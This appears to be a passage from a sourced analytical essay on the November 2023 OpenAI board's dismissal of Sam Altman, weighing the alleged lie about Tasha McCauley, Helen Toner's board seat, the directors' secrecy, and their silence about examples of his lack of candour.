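If Altman lied about McCauley's view, that could have justified dismissing him even if it changed nobody's vote, and the incident could also have swayed a director without being serious enough to justify the dismissal. Much of the evidence about what moved the four directors in November 2023 comes from the directors themselves or people close to them. Whether the incident justified their decision depends less on that evidence than on what a board should expect of its chief executive.

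### What moved the four directors

According to *CEO of the Year 2023*, a TIME profile of Altman (Bajekal, 2023), two people familiar with the board's discussions said the incident did not prompt the decision to dismiss him. They said it was representative of how he undermined good governance, and was one of several incidents that convinced the four directors they could not supervise OpenAI if they could not trust Altman.

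These sources had reasons both to overstate and to understate the incident's role. A lie about a colleague is easy for the public to understand, so emphasizing it would have helped the directors' case. But if the dismissal had seemed to follow directly from an attempt to remove Toner from the board, it would have looked like retaliation, which the directors may have wanted to avoid.

CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. Her testimony agrees with the TIME account, as does her podcast interview, in which she said the incident happened after talk of a dismissal had begun.

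Sutskever had already been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting for a board on which Altman's friends had no majority. Zvi thinks this explains the timing, since the departures of 2023 "made the math work where it didn't before". The departures explain why the vote was possible, but not why it came in November, because the board had already shrunk to six before Altman began his campaign against Toner. They also do not explain why the three independent directors agreed with Sutskever, since as far as anyone knows they had not been waiting for such a moment.

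Complaints from inside the company probably contributed more to the dismissal than this incident did. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that a few senior leaders had approached the board that autumn, alleging that Altman set employees against one another and created chaos. Several employees also said they feared retaliation from him. The newspaper's sources said the complaints prompted a review of his conduct and were a major factor in the decision. The directors weighed the loyalty Altman inspired in parts of the company against the risk of losing leaders who found working with him intolerable.

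Sutskever may have been one of the people the directors feared losing. In October Altman promoted Jakub Pachocki to Sutskever's level, and The New York Times reported that Sutskever then told several directors he might quit. They reportedly took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had threatened to quit "categorically false". If the newspaper was right, the directors were under pressure to decide quickly for a reason unrelated to Toner.

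Other observers think Toner's seat mattered much more to the dismissal. Gwern, the pseudonymous commentator who thought Altman wanted a temporary majority, believed the directors had to stop him before he got it, because once he had filled the empty seats with allies, a later board would probably not have dismissed him, whatever it learned.

Toner's departure alone would not have saved Altman if Sutskever had still voted against him. But Sutskever changed sides within three days of the dismissal. Although the independent directors could not have known he would, they knew he had worked with Altman for eight years and still worked for him, so they had good reason to act while they had his vote.

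Only circumstantial evidence suggests that the directors acted when they did because Toner's seat was under threat. That explanation fits their interests and the order of events, but no director gives it in the testimony that reporters have quoted. About three weeks also passed between Altman's attempt to remove Toner in late October and the vote to dismiss him. Directors who expected to lose a colleague any day might have moved faster, although they also needed time to confer and to read Sutskever's memo.

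### The messages about effective altruism

The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the dismissal, OpenAI executives messaged each other in a Slack channel that Sutskever could read. They worried that the press would portray the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize the risks of advanced AI. Its best-known follower, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had just been convicted of fraud. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning it should distance itself further from the movement.

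Some of the executives' worries were about Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about the same connection in his deposition. He said that Open Philanthropy was, or had been, associated with Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

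Some readers of the Journal's report concluded that the messages turned Sutskever against Altman. They reasoned that Altman had told directors his problem with Toner was her paper, and that the messages showed a different motive. If so, Sutskever would have had written proof that Altman was not being candid about why he wanted her removed.

Sutskever's later testimony makes this unlikely, because he had turned against Altman long before then and could hardly have assembled his memos on Altman and Brockman in the two days that remained. The Journal also did not report that Altman wrote any of the messages it quoted. Altman could have objected to both Toner's paper and her associations without lying about either. At most, the exchange may have persuaded Sutskever that the campaign against Toner was still under way and that waiting was risky.

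The theory that the directors dismissed Altman because a technical breakthrough had frightened them has little support. Fortune reported that Toner rejected it in her podcast interview. The board told people in November 2023 that it had no dispute with Altman over the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of its research or its commercial plans.

### Whether the vote would have happened anyway

Sutskever would almost certainly have voted to dismiss Altman even without the disputed statement. He wanted "termination", and the public parts of his memo rest on other complaints. Toner was already discussing a dismissal, though Altman's attempt to remove her can only have strengthened her view. McCauley accepted in her deposition that the incident was among those that led to the dismissal, but the published passage does not show how much it mattered to her. D'Angelo has not publicly explained his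 reasons.

With all six directors taking part, the dismissal needed the votes of all four who supported it. So even if the incident was a small part of the case against Altman, it could have decided the result by persuading one hesitant director. That director would most likely have been McCauley, who could compare what Altman reportedly said about her with her own memory. But there is no direct evidence that she was undecided, and participants' accounts suggest that the directors would probably have reached the same decision without the incident, perhaps somewhat later.

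### Whether one lie would have been enough

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the strongest case that the incident justified the dismissal. On his blog, thezvi, he considers it sufficient grounds even without the other complaints about Altman. He objects to the purpose of the alleged lie as well as the lie itself. In his view, a chief executive who deceives directors about one another to change who sits on the board is trying to choose his own supervisors, and the board can't weigh that against his achievements as it would an ordinary management fault.

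In his post on Sutskever's testimony, Zvi writes that he finds Altman "well 'above replacement'" at running OpenAI and would not want to swap him for a generic executive. That would be a reason to keep Altman if dismissal were a judgment about performance. These opinions are compatible because Zvi thinks the board has to be able to remove Altman however well he does the job, and that it loses this ability if he can deceive its members into removing one another.

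Deterrence is another reason for a severe penalty. If the board had caught Altman in a deliberate lie about McCauley and let him stay with a warning, he would have lost little by an attempt that could have brought him a friendlier board. A chief executive in that position might well try again more carefully.

The argument depends on Altman having known that what he said was false, and the public evidence does not establish that. thezvi makes his verdict conditional on Hagey's reporting being accurate, but he then writes, of her whole list of complaints, that either the board had a duty to dismiss Altman or its members "are outright lying about what happened". He leaves out the possibility that the directors honestly reported what they had learned but were wrong about what Altman believed. If Altman misread McCauley, he was careless about a subject that called for great care, which deserves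 a reprimand but is not obviously a reason to dismiss him.

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, but this cannot settle whether the alleged lie justified his dismissal. The firm may have found that he did not lie, or that he did but that the lie required a less severe response from the board than Zvi thinks.

Altman's defenders tend to reject both the allegation and the standard by which he was judged. Ron Conway, an investor and mentor whom Altman called soon after his dismissal, told TIME that the board had acted over "nitpicky, unfireable, not even close to fireable offenses". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a comment quoted by Zvi that history would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Neither remark addresses the allegation about McCauley. Conway's description might fit some complaints about Altman's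 management style, but it is hard to apply to a deliberate lie told to remove a director.

### Toner's stake in the decision

Toner voted on whether to dismiss Altman while he was trying to get her off the board. That made her a poor judge of whether his campaign against her was an honest disagreement, and a more cautious board might have asked her to abstain.

Toner's abstention would have left the other three directors who voted to dismiss Altman one vote short of a majority if all six directors had taken part. If directors always had to abstain from voting on a chief executive who was trying to remove them, he could protect himself by campaigning against any director likely to vote for his dismissal. Altman had at least as large a stake in the outcome as Toner did, and he would have had a vote too.

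The motives of the other three matter more, since Toner could not have dismissed Altman by herself. Sutskever had disapproved of her paper and had at one point supported her departure, so his vote is hard to attribute to loyalty to her. McCauley may have resented being misquoted. D'Angelo, who voted with them, had the least personal involvement in the quarrel, as far as anyone outside the board knows. He was also the only one of the four whom both sides accepted on the next board. This makes Toner's revenge a less plausible explanation for the dismissal, though it does not establish that the directors had judged the incident correctly.

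### Whether the board should have asked him first

The directors never asked Altman about the allegation before they voted, which is harder to defend. Even a false or evasive answer would have given them much better grounds for dismissing him and something definite to tell the staff.

The board also had milder options. A written reprimand would have warned Altman not to speak for absent directors, and he could not have excused a second incident as carelessness. An outside inquiry could have collected messages and interviewed each director separately. Altman ran the company throughout the three-month WilmerHale review.

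The directors reply that any warning would have let Altman stop them. One person familiar with their discussions told Bajekal that if Altman had "an inkling" of what they were considering, he "would bring the full force of his skills and abilities to bear". They expected him to gather support and attack their credibility. An inquiry would have given him months to do so while three board seats were still unfilled. The later review went smoothly partly because it was run by a new board whose members Altman had agreed to.

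The directors kept their plan secret until it was complete, so Altman could not respond before they decided. On the evening of 16 November, Sutskever asked Altman to talk at noon the next day. When Altman joined the call, every director except Brockman was there, and Sutskever told him that he was dismissed and that the news would soon be public.

The events of the following days support the directors' fear of Altman's influence. He began contacting investors and mentors almost at once, and most of the staff soon backed him. But those events also weaken the case for the board's secrecy, which delayed his response only until the announcement. Employees and investors were unprepared for the dismissal, and Altman could present himself as condemned without a hearing.

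The need for surprise also justifies less than the directors seem to have thought. It was a reason not to tell Altman that they were considering dismissing him, but a weaker reason not to ask him about McCauley. A director who had heard conflicting reports could have raised the question as an ordinary misunderstanding, though that might still have made Altman suspicious. The directors could also have suspended him on 17 November and heard his answer before making the decision final. That would have kept most of the surprise, although the staff might have revolted against a suspension too.

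When Eddy asked in Sutskever's deposition whether the process had been correct, Sutskever replied, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed." He blamed this on the board's inexperience "in board matters". TIME's sources attributed the haste to fear of what Altman would do. Both explanations could be right, since a more experienced board might have faced the same danger but prepared for it better, for example by deciding in advance what to tell employees.

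His criticism carries more weight because he helped bring about the dismissal, but he shares responsibility for the secrecy and for the evidence that nobody checked. His answer addressed only the process, and in the published pages of his deposition he does not say that dismissing Altman was the wrong decision.

### Why the directors did not publish the example

The board's announcement accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example. The disputed statement would have been an obvious example, since it takes only a sentence to explain. According to Duhigg's New Yorker article, the directors would not cite even the campaign against Toner when people asked for examples.

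Bajekal reports that the directors found it difficult to share specifics for legal and confidentiality reasons. They also came under legal pressure after the announcement. Toner told The Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign immediately (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). Toner called this an intimidation tactic. A director who had just heard such a warning would have been wary of publicly accusing Altman of lying, especially if the accusation rested on a private conversation she had not heard.

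According to thezvi, Hagey also reports that the directors wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. This would explain their silence about GPT-4 Turbo and Altman's treatment of his executives. It is a poor explanation of their silence about McCauley, because that story came from McCauley herself and from Sutskever, whose part in the dismissal was public almost immediately.

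The directors may have feared that publicising the allegation would do them more harm than good. One rumour that weekend was that a personal vendetta lay behind the dismissal, and an announcement about a quarrel over Toner's seat could have strengthened it. Altman could also have replied that he had misunderstood McCauley. Only Sutskever could have contradicted him about what Altman had told him, and by the early hours of 20 November Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions. The directors therefore had at most a little over two days after the dismissal to use the example with his support.

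### What the silence cost them

People outside the board had no example to judge, so they supplied their own explanations for the dismissal. Robison reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the directors had not acted out of a desire to slow OpenAI's work, and that the decision concerned their ability to supervise the company.

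Sutskever testified that when executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission, and that she put it even more directly than that. This was a defensible point about a nonprofit's duties, and Toner has stood by it. But employees who did not know why the board had dismissed Altman must have heard it as a sign that she did not care whether the company survived.

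The directors had expected pressure from investors, but they misjudged the reaction inside OpenAI. Two people familiar with their thinking told Bajekal that this was partly because senior leaders had complained to the directors about Altman. The directors seem to have assumed that those leaders would accept his removal.

It is uncertain how much a better explanation would have helped. Zvi thinks the dismissal would have succeeded if Murati and the board, including Sutskever, had explained their reasons from the start and otherwise handled it well. He calls their refusal to explain, together with Murati's failure to back the board, "fatal". Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said at Davos in January 2024 that Altman returned because employees pressed for what they believed was the "right thing", according to Fortune (2024). Employees who sincerely thought the board had acted unjustly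 might have changed their minds if they had known what it accused him of.

Employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had planned a sale of staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion for the week after the dismissal, and some people expected to make millions from it. An account of what Altman had told Sutskever about McCauley would not have removed their fear of losing that money, so many of them might have believed the allegation and still wanted him back.

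The directors made Murati interim chief executive without telling her why they had dismissed Altman, according to thezvi. She might have been easier to persuade, because she believed that Altman had misreported a colleague's opinion to her too, which gave her reason to take the disputed statement seriously. Within two days she was working to bring him back.

Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and did not realise that she would decide the outcome, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg technology conference. Murati told the conference in June 2026 that she had always been clear about what she needed to do, and said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She had in sworn testimony criticised Altman's honesty only weeks before, so her support for his return did not depend on thinking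 the complaints against him were false.
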